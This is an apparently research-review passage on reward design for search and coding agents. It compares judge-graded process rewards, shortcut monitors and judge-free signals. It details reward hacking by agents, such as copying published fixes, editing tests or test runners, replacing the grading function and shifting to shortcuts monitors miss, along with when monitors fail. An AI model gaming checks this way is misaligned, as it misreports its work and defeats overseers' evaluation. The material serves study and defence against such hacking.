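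However, ARBOR has a weakness as a test of justification, because it keeps a criterion only while high scores on it tend to go with correct answers. The criterion "Did the agent find evidence before answering?" would survive on questions where evidence helps, but might not survive on questions the agent can answer from memory. ARBOR therefore rewards whatever kind of searching has recently led to right answers, which only partly overlaps with justified searching.

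### A person's search as the standard

Both systems use language models to define good research, whereas HaPRL, a visual search method by Chen and colleagues, takes its standard from a person. A single annotator made all 1,104 mouse recordings in about 28 hours. Software condensed each recording into a short description of where the annotator looked, in what order, and what they found.

The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, reads this description together with the image, the question and the agent's run. The agent itself never sees it. The judge gives five scores between 0 and 1:

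- whether the search followed what the question asked about
- whether the views the agent obtained support its answer
- whether each step added information
- whether it used the zoom tool sensibly
- whether its reasoning was concise and based on what it could see

The weights depend on the type of question. For a general search they are 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and for reading text in an image the second rises to 0.40. The weighted average P is the process grade, and the reward is

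R = O × P

This is the full answer gate of the five-run table. The judge doesn't need to grade wrong runs, since they earn 0 anyway.

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the average accuracy over six benchmarks was 44.26% with HaPRL and 33.98% with an outcome reward on the same data. On three other models, the gain was between 2.48 and 6.34 points.

The gain of 10.28 points overstates the effect of grading. Chen and colleagues had first trained the model on example runs to teach it to zoom, which cut its accuracy from 40.07% to 31.36%. Outcome training never made up that loss. With a gentler introduction to zooming that left the model at 39.84%, outcome training reached 43.15% and HaPRL reached 49.02%. This difference of 5.87 points is still large and is the better estimate of what grading adds.

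Most of the original gain came from the human recordings. When the judge used the same five scores without them, accuracy was 36.41%. Adding a search path written by another model that had been given the answer raised it to 39.85%. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the dead ends in human searches. A path written backwards from the answer goes straight to the target, so an agent that sensibly checks two places looks wasteful by comparison. A person's search includes some wrong turns, which can show the judge how much exploration is reasonable for that image. When the researchers gave the judge recordings from the wrong questions, accuracy fell to 28.63%, below the level before reinforcement learning.

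Chen and colleagues also conclude that an outcome reward makes an agent search worse, even when its answers improve. After outcome training, their agent's accuracy on the hardest benchmark rose from 6.60% to 8.49%, but the average process grade of its correct runs fell from 71.54 to 65.56.

This is thin evidence for the first view. Those accuracies match 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106, so the averages depend on a handful of runs. Across all six benchmarks, the grade barely changed, from 81.99 before outcome training to 82.08 after. It fell on two benchmarks and rose on four. The safer reading is that outcome training didn't improve the search.

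HaPRL raised the grade to 84.77, with gains on every benchmark. But the paper names no judge for this measure other than the one that graded the training runs, and an agent trained on a judge's grades should score better with that judge. This concern applies less to the results for outcome training, because that agent was never rewarded with the judge's grades. Accuracy is measured by comparing final answers with references, so its rise doesn't depend on the process grade.

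### Grading each step as the agent takes it

A grade for the whole run still gives all its steps the same advantage. *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, 2026) addresses this by comparing single steps. In its method, SLATE, the agent writes five alternatives for its next step from the same point in the run. A judge, Gemma 3 27B, scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. The agent continues from one of the five, favoring high scores.

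The judge scores reasoning, queries and answers separately, each as −1, 0 or +1. It sees the run so far, and for answers also the reference. A step that ends in a search earns

r = reasoning + query

and a step that ends in an answer earns

r = reasoning + answer + 0.1 × (4 − t)/4

where t is the number of the step and four is the maximum. The last term is a bonus for stopping early. It is worth 0.075 at the first step and nothing at the fourth. Samarinas and colleagues added it because an agent could otherwise keep making acceptable searches, and earning acceptable scores, after it already had what it needed.

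The bonus is small, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose that at the first step four alternatives propose excellent searches, which earn 2 each, and the fifth guesses "Copenhagen". If the judge gives the guess full marks for reasoning, it earns 2.075. That is only 0.075 more than each search, yet the guess gets an advantage of +2 and each search gets −0.5, so training strongly reinforces the guess. If the judge gives the reasoning 0, the guess earns 1.075 and its advantage is −2, so training strongly discourages it.

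The judge's instructions require reasoning to rest only on the question and the context, so a guess from memory should lose that point. The bonus also goes to wrong answers. At the first step, a wrong answer with reasoning that gets high marks earns 0.075, slightly more than a search with neutral marks. Samarinas and colleagues did not test the bonus separately, so its effect on premature answers is unknown.

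Comparing steps from a shared starting point makes the estimate of each step's advantage less noisy. In ordinary GRPO, the advantage of one step also depends on chance variation in all the others. Samarinas and colleagues prove that their method reduces the variance of the advantage estimate to at most 1/T of its usual value in a run of T steps. The proof assumes that the run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, that the step rewards are independent given what came before, and that they vary about equally.

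SLATE's average exact match over seven benchmarks is 0.461 on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1. The two aren't matched, because SLATE uses GRPO and the Search-R1 scores are published ones that Jin and colleagues obtained with PPO. A closer comparison is between SLATE and two versions that kept its step-by-step sampling but rewarded exact match instead of using grades. On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, the full method scored 0.401 and those versions scored 0.377 and 0.368, so the grades seem to add about two to three points. A version that kept the grades but sampled whole runs scored 0.390, so most of the improvement came from the grades.

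### Grading less of the search

Some designs keep the idea of judging the process but give the judge a narrower task. Xu, Wu and colleagues look at the links in the agent's record: whether its reasoning justifies each query, whether the retrieved text supports the reasoning that follows, and whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer. Agents trained on outcomes alone already wrote queries that matched their reasoning, so the team's method, VERITAS, gives that link no weight in training. The best version rewards only the link from retrieved text to reasoning:

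R = O + 0.05 × (support for the reasoning)

The judge is a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the same model and training method, average exact match over the seven benchmarks that Search-R1 used rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Three repetitions scored between 0.442 and 0.446, so the gain is small but probably real. The share of reasoning supported by the retrieved text rose from 61% to 70%. Adding a reward for the link from reasoning to answer did not improve accuracy further.

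VERITAS uses only the outcome reward for the first pass through the data, then gradually adds the grade. When the grade was active from the start, the agent's reasoning was better supported, at 77%, but exact match was only 0.433.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained one agent on 400 questions with HaPRL's grade and another on the same questions with an outcome reward, then trained both on the same 600 further questions with only an outcome reward. Over three repetitions, the agent that had started with grades gained 5.83 points in this second stage and the other gained 0.88. One possible explanation is HaPRL's gate, which rewards the process only when the answer is correct. VERITAS can reward the process even when the answer is wrong, so an agent that is still often wrong has more opportunity to earn the process reward alone. The tasks also differ. HaPRL's agent had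 just learned to zoom and was doing it badly, so it had more to gain from early guidance.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CW-GRPO, in which a judge can redistribute a run's credit among its search rounds but cannot change the total. The method first calculates each run's advantage from the outcome. For correct runs, the judge then marks every search round that found new, relevant evidence and reasoned correctly. The marked rounds share the credit that would have gone to all the search rounds, and the others get none. If a correct run has an advantage of +0.5 and two of its four searches qualify, those two get +1 each and the other two get 0. The final answer keeps +0.5.

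This limits the damage a bad grade can do, but it can't stop lucky answers from being rewarded. Run C has no searches, so its guess keeps its full +0.5. CW-GRPO trains an agent to recognize which searches helped in a successful run, but not whether the success was justified. About 14% of the search rounds in correct runs lost their credit in training. Accuracy rose from 29.88% to 31.38% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.00% to 22.31% for a smaller one. The test had 400 questions, so the larger gain is equivalent to six more correct answers.

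### Process credit for wrong answers

Researchers who grade the whole search disagree about how much reward a careful but wrong run should get. An answer gate gives run E, which is such a run, no reward. If the monitor's grade is added to the outcome at half weight, runs A to E get rewards of 1.45, 1.45, 1.15, 1.05 and 0.45. Their advantages are +0.93, +0.93, +0.11, −0.16 and −1.80, so E is still far behind and the guess in C is slightly reinforced. In a mixed group like this one, adding a modest grade does little to help careful runs that fail.

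Adding the monitor's grade to the reward mainly affects groups in which every answer is wrong. If the monitor gives one of five wrong runs 0.9 and the others 0.1, that run's advantage is +2 and the others get −0.5. These values are the same whether the grade has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01, because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks with the weight. Training then reinforces the highest-graded wrong run as strongly as it would reinforce a single correct answer, which is useful if the run searched well and was unlucky but harmful if the agent only presented a wrong answer well.

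Zhang and colleagues tested this by extending CaRR's grade to wrong runs. Their small model's average fell from 36.6% to 27.1%, below the 28.7% it reached with outcome training. They explain that early in training, many groups contain few correct answers, or many runs that exceed the length limit and earn 0, so some wrong runs get positive advantages. They also compared CaRR with an earlier method that gives wrong runs partial credit for finding the right intermediate names. On the large model, the earlier method averaged 33.7% against 35.6% for outcome training at the shorter text limit, and 38.4% against 37.0% at the longer one.

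ARBOR is the main evidence on the other side. It adds its grade to both right and wrong runs, and it still improved all three models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 14.3% of groups had only wrong runs and gave the policy nothing to learn from; with ARBOR, that share fell to 5.6%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ARBOR also scored 3.5 to 4.4 points higher than a method that discards groups whose runs are all right or all wrong.

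The two results can both be right, because the grades measure different things. CaRR grades the final response, so a wrong candidate that fits eight of ten clues and has good citations scores highly. An agent rewarded for such responses learns to defend near misses. ARBOR compares how the agents searched, using criteria that had to agree with correct answers in other groups. Its questions were also easier, so it had fewer all-wrong groups in which a bad grade could mislead the policy. Liu and colleagues report no version of ARBOR with a gate, which might have done even better.

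Wang and colleagues point out that a failed run often contains sensible queries that found nothing because the document collection lacked the fact or the search engine missed it. The record then shows no particular mistake, and any judge that has to rank the steps anyway is likely to add noise. CW-GRPO therefore spreads the blame for a wrong answer evenly over all the search rounds. This avoids inventing distinctions between rounds, but it still discourages the sensible queries.

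A compromise is to rank failures without ever paying for them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, do this in a method called PPR. A judge grades each step against a set of written principles, and the step earns

r = P + O − 1

where P is the step's grade between 0 and 1. In a correct run the step earns P. In a wrong run it earns P − 1, so a careful step loses 0.1 and a careless one might lose 0.9. They found that simply combining process and outcome rewards made training unstable, and they report relative gains of up to 15% over earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

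Even this rule doesn't guarantee that training discourages every wrong run. PPR uses PPO, which compares rewards with a prediction, so a step with a reward of -0.1 can still become more likely if the predicted reward was -0.5. Step rewards also add up, so without heavy discounting, a correct run with four searches graded 0.9 each gets 3.6 for its process, while run B gets 0.9 for its single search, even though B found all the evidence it needed.

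A gate is the safer default when the monitor grades the final response, particularly on questions the agent usually gets wrong. Credit for failed runs is easier to defend when the monitor grades the search itself and its criteria have already worked on questions where some runs succeeded. In either case, the designer has to check how normalisation changes the grade's effect, because a weight that looks negligible in the formula can determine the whole update.

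## The second view: a monitor should only penalise known shortcuts

Researchers who hold the second view give the monitor a list of known kinds of misconduct, and it checks the record only for signs of these. If it finds any, the run loses reward. Otherwise, the run keeps the reward its answer earned.

The main argument for this view is that known shortcuts leave evidence. In run D, the agent opened a page known to contain test answers, and the page's address is in the log, so a monitor only has to find it there. Grading run A requires the monitor to judge how good the search was, and two careful people could disagree about that. The monitor's mistakes are also easier to correct than they would be with a grade of 0.6, because a developer can see which entry on the list it matched and fix that entry.

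This kind of monitor also doesn't penalise justified early answers. Nothing in run B is on the list of known shortcuts, so B gets the same reward as A, and the agent gains nothing by padding B with more queries. A graded monitor gives B the same reward only if it detects that one page was enough. The grade that Zhang and colleagues designed rewards citing every clue, even when half of them settle the answer.

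The best-documented example is a monitor for coding agents.

### The Qwen team's monitor

In *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team trains agents to fix real bugs in software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the team takes a bug that the project's programmers have already fixed, undoes the fix and asks the agent to repair the code. The agent earns its reward if the repaired code passes a set of tests. The original fix is public, so an agent with internet access can find and copy it, much as the agent in run D copied from an answer sheet.

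The team had already removed the easiest opportunities for shortcuts by deleting later changes from each project's recorded history and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then searched training runs for seven suspicious behaviors, and the team compared how often runs with each behavior passed the tests.

| Behavior | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
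| Retrieving the published fix or another ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Adapting the repair to how the grader probably works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
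| Changing how the tests are run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| All runs | | 59.99% |

Five of the seven behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates, so a reward for passing tests would tend to discourage them anyway. Only retrieving a solution was clearly associated with a higher pass rate, at 72% compared with an average of 60%. It was rare, but training would make it more common because it succeeds more often than average. The correlation is weak, at 0.05, and agents may retrieve solutions more often on particular kinds of task, so the 12-point difference is only a rough measure of how much copying helps.

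The monitor logs the agent's commands, its network requests, its use of the project's version history, the files it opened or edited, and the final repair. It checks this record against a set of patterns. Each pattern has three parts:

- the evidence that would appear in the record
- the risk, meaning what the agent could learn that it shouldn't
- the intervention to apply

In one run, for example, the agent worked out that change number 2388 in a public project had fixed the fault it was working on, and requested the file listing what that change altered. The request is evidence of a shortcut, because the agent could pass the tests by copying the published fix.

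When a run matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor penalises individual tokens to reduce the reward for the shortcut. A penalty on the whole run would also discourage any honest work in it. Such mixed runs seem to be common. *BenchShield* (2026), which studies cheating in tests of AI agents, found cheating in 314 of 456 runs and reports that agents did legitimate work before they cheated. Checking the starting conditions or the final answer would therefore miss the cheating, so the monitor has to read the whole record.

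The list grows during training. After each stretch, the Qwen team samples runs from the current agent, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in these runs. If a shortcut recurs, it goes on the list, and the next stretch uses the updated monitor.

### Fewer passes, but more of them clean

The team compared agents trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software faults. These are the averages:

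| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Run triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Run passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Run passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Run passed the tests, clean or not | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. The raw pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

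The 20-point rise in clean passes came from an increase in clean runs, which were no more likely to succeed than before. Without the monitor, 62.24% of runs were clean, and about 65% of those passed. With it, 98.69% were clean, and about 61% of those passed. The additional clean runs included tasks where the agent would previously have taken a shortcut. This is still an improvement, and it may understate the agent's skill if those tasks were harder. The training curves in *The Verification Horizon* also show the unmonitored agent's clean pass rate dropping sharply late in training, so some of the difference comes from the monitor preventing that drop.

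The more serious problem is that the monitor used in training also defines "clean", so an agent that discovered a shortcut missing from the list would always count as clean. The reported results don't include a separate count, by people or by a different detector, of the shortcuts used. The fall in the raw pass rate is mildly reassuring, because an agent that had replaced every listed shortcut with an equally effective unlisted one would still pass about 69% of the time. But the agent could still have replaced some of them. A more direct test would be to cut off the network and see whether the monitored agent still passes 61% of the time. The paper reports a test without network access for another model, but not for this agent.

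### Shortcuts missing from the list

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a monitor that can detect only some kinds of cheating. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO cheated often, and in some settings they cheated only in ways the monitor could detect. When the researchers penalised the runs it flagged, the agents learned to cheat often in ways it never flagged.

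Part of the explanation may be that GRPO scores runs against each other. Suppose a monitor penalises the guess in run C but doesn't cover the use of a leaked page in run D. With a penalty of 1, C's reward drops to 0 and the group's mean drops from 0.8 to 0.6. D's advantage then rises from +0.5 to +0.82, so training reinforces the undetected shortcut more strongly than it would without a monitor. The honest runs A and B gain just as much. The agent moves towards whichever succeeds more often, research or leaked pages, and on hard questions that is likely to be leaked pages.

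The Qwen team's reviewing agent is meant to deal with this, but it has to detect the new shortcut while the shortcut is still rare enough to correct. People miss shortcuts too. The annotators for *BenchShield* found a recurring trick that their classification didn't cover, in which the agent submits a file containing code that runs when the grading program opens it.

### Penalising a flagged run or discarding it

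Once the monitor has flagged a run, the developer can lower its reward or drop it from the update. Here is what each choice does to the five runs if the monitor correctly flags C and D:

| Run | No monitor | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full search | +0.50 | +1.07 | +1.22 | +1.12 | +0.71 |
| B, one sufficient search | +0.50 | +1.07 | +1.22 | +1.12 | +0.71 |
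| C, guess | +0.50 | −0.27 | −0.82 | −1.12 | none |
| D, leaked answer | +0.50 | −0.27 | −0.82 | −1.12 | none |
| E, careful but wrong | −2.00 | −1.60 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.41 |

With a penalty of 0.5, a detected shortcut still gets a higher reward than an honest failure. With a penalty of 1, the two rewards are equal, and only a larger penalty makes the shortcut's lower. *hacktrace* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter coding agent with the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass, ψ is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After 120 training steps with λ = 0.5, between 53% and 81% of the passing runs cheated, depending on the monitor. With λ = 1, 30% to 39% still did, and only stronger penalties suppressed the shortcuts.

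The weakness of discarding flagged runs is that it doesn't train the agent against the shortcut, while any shortcut the monitor misses still gets a positive advantage. Training can therefore only reinforce the shortcut, though more slowly than without a monitor. The benefit is that a false alarm loses only one run's worth of data, whereas a penalty would train the agent away from something it did right.

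A benchmark of interventions published in December 2025 compared penalising flagged runs with discarding them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole because the model could write its own version of the function that tested its answers. Without any intervention, it learned to do this within about 100 training steps, and by the end it was passing off wrong answers this way 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, the rate stayed at about 0% under penalties but rose to 0.9% under discarding. The model still tried to replace the test function in some runs whose code was correct, and the monitor did not remove those runs.

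The difference grew with imperfect monitors. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the training runs that used discarding, but in only one that used penalties. In one of the failed runs, the monitor discarded more than half of the responses, so the few shortcuts it missed made up a large part of what the model learned from. With equally accurate monitors, though, models trained with discarding had a solve rate about 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties. Each setting had only three training runs, and their results varied a lot.

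A larger study by the same team (Wong and colleagues, November 2026) was less encouraging. It used ten training runs per setting, each twice as long as before, and tested two realistic monitors on the same loophole. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on unrelated examples of deception. The other was a large language model that read the response and had a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. With either monitor used as a penalty, most training runs still ended in cheating.

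The earlier probe had prevented cheating completely when used as a penalty, but it had learned from examples of this loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples from three of their own unmonitored runs, it too suppressed the cheating. This supports the second view's claim that a specific shortcut is easier to police than misconduct in general, but it also means that someone has to notice the shortcut before they can train a probe to detect it.

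Wong and colleagues set the probe's alarm threshold on one dataset and then measured how it performed on the programming task:

| False-alarm rate the threshold was set for | False-alarm rate on the programming task | Share of cheating caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

A developer who chose a threshold expecting a 10% false-alarm rate would actually have flagged four in ten honest responses. The strict setting avoided this but missed most of the cheating. In training, penalties with strict thresholds or low weights didn't reduce cheating. But when the penalty rose with the probe's or judge's suspicion score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct answer, 40% of training runs degenerated until the model gave almost only wrong answers.

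Simple arithmetic shows how good a monitor has to be. Suppose a shortcut always earns the reward of 1, honest work succeeds with probability s, and the monitor catches a share q of shortcuts and wrongly flags a share f of honest runs. With a penalty of w, a shortcut earns 1 − wq on average and honest work earns s − wf. Honest work pays better only if

q > f + (1 − s)/w

In the programming task, the model solved about 35% of the problems honestly when cheating began. With a penalty of 1 and a 10% false alarm rate, the monitor therefore has to catch more than 75% of shortcuts. If the model solved only 5% honestly, the monitor would have to catch more than 105%, which is impossible. In the 35% case, doubling the penalty lowers the requirement from 75% to 42.5%, but it also doubles what an honest run loses to a false alarm. The formula fits another result from Wong and colleagues: without a monitor,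 every training run on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on easier ones.

With the probe, discarding stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activations, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe already made. With the language-model judge, discarding brought no benefit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend discarding for probes, and stronger judges with a lower alarm threshold when using penalties.

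They tried both recommendations, along with easier training questions, on a medical chat task where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The probe's false-alarm rate was 48%, which would make it hard to defend using it as a penalty. When they used it to discard flagged responses instead, the model agreed with wrong diagnoses no more often than one trained without the loophole, but performance fell by 1.2 points. The judge reduced this behavior equally well without lowering performance. On a third task, writing biographies, the simpler judge had failed to reduce padding with invented facts and the probe had little effect, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold eliminated the padding.

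A process monitor for a research agent would usually be a language model that reads the run, so these results support a penalty large enough to put a detected shortcut below an honest failure. Discarding runs makes more sense when the developer is collecting examples for a model to imitate, because losing some good ones does little harm. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a command-line agent, also uses discarding in reinforcement learning. It excludes confirmed cheating from training and sends doubtful cases for review.

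### From coding to research

No published study appears to have trained a research agent on the open web against a pattern monitor like the Qwen team's. The coding results probably apply best to leaked answers, but even there, shortcuts are harder to distinguish from legitimate research than they are in coding. The Qwen list classes searching for the exact title of a problem report or the wording of an error message as suspicious, but a research agent can reasonably start by putting the question into a search engine.

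Whether the agent then finds the answer or copies it depends on the page. A biography of Utzon is evidence and an answer sheet isn't, but some pages are harder to classify. A quiz site might give "Copenhagen" with a paragraph of explanation, and a forum post might work through the same question with links to good sources. A careful person would probably follow those links and cite what they led to. A monitor could check whether the agent did so, but it would then be judging the research rather than just matching a pattern.

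In clear cases, blocking a shortcut is better than punishing the agent for using it. *IQuest-Q1* blocks forbidden actions and notifies the agent, so the agent can carry on with the task. *Long-MDR* blocks benchmark repositories and public answer pages when it tests its research agent. A developer who knows the address of an answer page can also block it during training, so the agent can still learn something useful from the run. The monitor is needed for pages that nobody has listed yet.

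Premature answers are harder for this view to handle, because the Qwen list covers only things an agent does, such as requesting a file or editing a test, and an agent answers prematurely by leaving something out. The agent that found a film by the right director from the right year, but never checked the prize, took no forbidden action. To catch it, a monitor has to work out what the question required and whether the evidence covers it, which is the kind of judgment the second view is supposed to avoid.

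### Counting searches instead

Developers of research agents have mostly used rules that a program can check by counting. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) train an agent to answer questions from a fixed collection of 15 million documents. An answer given without using any tools earns −0.5, even if it is correct. Otherwise, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A guess from memory therefore scores below a wrong answer given after using a tool, as it should. But adding one pointless query raises the reward for a correct guess from −0.5 to 1, which gives the agent an incentive to add one.

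Their filter on the training questions is probably the better safeguard. It removes any question that the original model can answer without tools, which leaves fewer questions that the model can answer from memory.

Tan and colleagues also penalise opening too many documents, because their agents had started to reopen pages. The penalty starts when an agent opens more than 1.5 pages per search and rises steadily to a maximum of 0.5 at 2.5 pages per search. Run B, with one search and one page, loses nothing. If the agent had opened three results from that search to compare them, a justified answer would have lost half its reward. The agent could have avoided the penalty by running a second search it didn't need.

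*Long-MDR* penalises stopping too soon by deducting 0.10 from a run that ends unsuccessfully after fewer than three tool calls. Since the rule exempts correct answers, it doesn't penalise run B, but it doesn't penalise the guess in run C either. The reward can't go below zero, so a completely wrong answer earns 0 with or without the penalty, and only a partly correct one loses anything, for example dropping from 0.3 to 0.2. A run also loses 0.10 for repeated searches, even when its answer is correct, so a careful agent that repeats a query can earn less than one that guesses. The paper's experiments concern the training schedule and don't show what these penalties contributed.

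Other rules push the agent to search less. The Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), lets its agent search freely for a set number of rounds and then penalises each further round. It also penalises repeating a recent query or reopening a recent page. None of these penalties applies to short runs. Earlier, when the team collects example runs for the agent to imitate, it discards any that are too short or show obvious guessing.

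*SAAS* (2026) goes further and penalises every search on questions it classifies as not needing one. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond a minimum number. Both penalties apply only if the answer is fully correct, so the agent can't gain by giving up early with a wrong answer. When the model reliably knows the answer, this rewards answering from memory, which SearchMaster penalises. Each rule could make sense for its own purpose, since SAAS is meant to avoid unnecessary searches and SearchMaster is meant to make its agent use evidence. But both depend on the number of searches, which doesn't show whether the agent had enough evidence when it answered.

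*FORT-Searcher* (2026) comes closest to providing a real pattern for premature answers. It checks successful runs for answers that the agent produces before finding the evidence, and human annotators confirmed that this corresponds to taking a shortcut. The researchers use the check to compare sets of training questions, not to penalise agents. As a penalty, it would catch an agent that writes "Copenhagen" and then searches for "Utzon Copenhagen", but also one that writes "probably Copenhagen", finds the biography and checks it properly. An agent could also avoid the penalty by keeping its first guess out of the record.

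## The third view: derive the signal without a judge

A rule that counts searches needs no judge, but it doesn't measure what each search achieved. Researchers who hold the third view try to measure this directly, usually by testing whether the agent can answer the question correctly after a search when it couldn't before.

Their main argument is that rewarding a judge's opinion gives training a second target besides correct answers. If a judge gives high scores to searches that split a question into neat parts, the agent will learn to split questions neatly, whether or not this leads to more correct answers. *OASES* raises this objection to rewards for relevance, correct formatting or a judge's preference. It adds that a fixed judge goes out of date because the way the agent searches changes during training. Some results from the first view fit the objection. For example, accuracy fell when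 Zhang and colleagues gave their grade too much weight.

If a search is valuable because it helps the agent reach the correct answer, a developer can measure its value with the rule that already scores the final answer. Training then has only one target, and the agent can't earn reward by pleasing a judge.

### Rewarding what a search makes answerable

After each search, OASES asks the model being trained to answer the question from what the run contains so far. A program scores this trial answer by its word overlap with the reference answer, as it does the final answer. If γₜ is the score after search t, and γ₀ is the score from the question alone, search t earns

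rₜ = α(γₜ − γₜ₋₁)

with α normally set to 0.5. The final answer earns its own score on top. Tian and colleagues used nearly the same difference to study finished agents, whereas here it becomes part of the reward.

Suppose a run has three searches and the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Search | Score before | Score after | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
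| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.35 |

The first and third searches earn credit, and the second earns none. However, OASES trains with PPO, which lets later rewards count towards earlier steps. If the second search turned up a name that the third needed, the second can still benefit from the third's reward.

The rewards add up to the total gain because the scores in between cancel:

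α[(γ₁ − γ₀) + (γ₂ − γ₁) + (γ₃ − γ₂)] = α(γ₃ − γ₀)

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35. An agent therefore can't earn more by adding pointless searches, or by losing the answer and finding it again. But with the step grades that Xu, Li and colleagues used, every extra well-graded search could increase the total.

On the Utzon question, suppose the model gets the birthplace wrong when given only the question, so γ₀ is 0. Runs A and B each earn 1 for the answer and 0.5 for their searches, although B searched only once. The guess in run C earns 1. If run E found the biography but misread it, its searches can still earn 0.5, which neither an outcome reward nor an answer gate would give it. But run D also earns 1.5, because the leaked answer is enough to answer the question.

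If the model already gets the answer right from the question alone, however, the searches add nothing, and A, B, C and D all earn 1. This is by design, since the instructions for the trial answers allow the model to use its internal knowledge.

Word overlap is a crude measure for this purpose. One question in the paper asks for the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*. The correct answer is April 14, 1955. The first search found the director's name but no date, and the trial answer changed from April 20, 1962 to April 14, 1950. The new date is still wrong, but it matches two of the three words instead of one, so the score rose from 0.333 to 0.667.

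In another example, the question was where the director of *Legally Blonde* studied, and the first search correctly identified him as Robert Luketic. But the score fell from 0.444 to 0.286, so a sensible search earned a negative reward. The score fell because the model's original guess, the University of Southern California, happened to share two words with the reference, "California Institute of the Arts", while its new guess, the University of Melbourne, shared only one.

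The trial answers must also be good enough to measure anything, and training an agent only to search can make them worse. In one run, such an agent correctly answered "reception room" to a question about a hall in the White House, but all its trial answers were wrong. Even after it had found the evidence, its last trial answer was "2,161,000", a number copied from an example in the prompt.

OASES therefore trains the model on its trial answers too, rewarding each by its own score. These answers make up only about 15% of the text the model generates during training.

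| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Process reward, no training on trial answers | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Full method | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

Without the extra training, the process reward made the agent slightly worse on all three benchmarks. Having a fixed outside model write the trial answers didn't help much either. Even when that model was GPT-4o, the agent scored lower on HotpotQA and MuSiQue than one trained only on outcomes.

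These results weaken the argument that doing without a judge leaves only one target. The reward still depends on how well a model answers from partial evidence, and when it answers poorly, the agent learns from bad measurements. But this problem is narrower than that of relying on a judge's taste, because a program can check every trial answer against the reference.

### Penalising searches the agent didn't need

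OASES gives a useless search no credit but doesn't penalise it. *AutoSearch* does. It also collects a trial answer after each search, and finds the first one that exactly matches the reference. If this happens after search k, each search up to that point earns

0.4/k − 0.05

and later searches lose 0.1 each. An agent that can answer after its second search therefore earns 0.15 for each of the first two and loses 0.1 for a third. If no trial answer is correct, each search earns 0.025, as encouragement to keep looking. A further reward pays for improvements in word overlap.

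The right number of searches depends on both the question and the model, so the researchers let the agent's own answers set the limit. They told Qwen2.5-14B to make a fixed number of searches. On simple factual questions it barely improved after the first search, but on the harder Bamboogle questions it improved up to the third search and then got worse. On Bamboogle, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at the second search and a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the last search.

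Removing the search-depth reward from the 3-billion-parameter agent raised its searches from 1.36 to 3.28 per question and lowered exact match from 44.3% to 43.3%. The extra searches apparently didn't improve accuracy. But AutoSearch treats checking as waste, so an agent that finds the right answer in one source can lose 0.1 for opening a second to confirm it.

*SAAS* tests whether a question needed any search. The policy attempts each question eight times, four with the search tool and four without.

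| Result of the eight attempts | Classification | Penalty in a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct answers without search | No search needed | 0.05 for every search |
| No correct answer without search, at least one with it | Search needed | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in any correct run |
| Anything else | Unclear | None |

The test has to run throughout training because the model changes. In a preliminary experiment, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Classifying the questions only once, before training, lowered the final accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 42.8%.

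SAAS also adds the penalties only after outcome training stops improving the agent. Applying them from the start lowered accuracy to 40.9%. In another experiment, a fixed penalty on every search made training collapse around step 250, as the agent gave up searches it needed.

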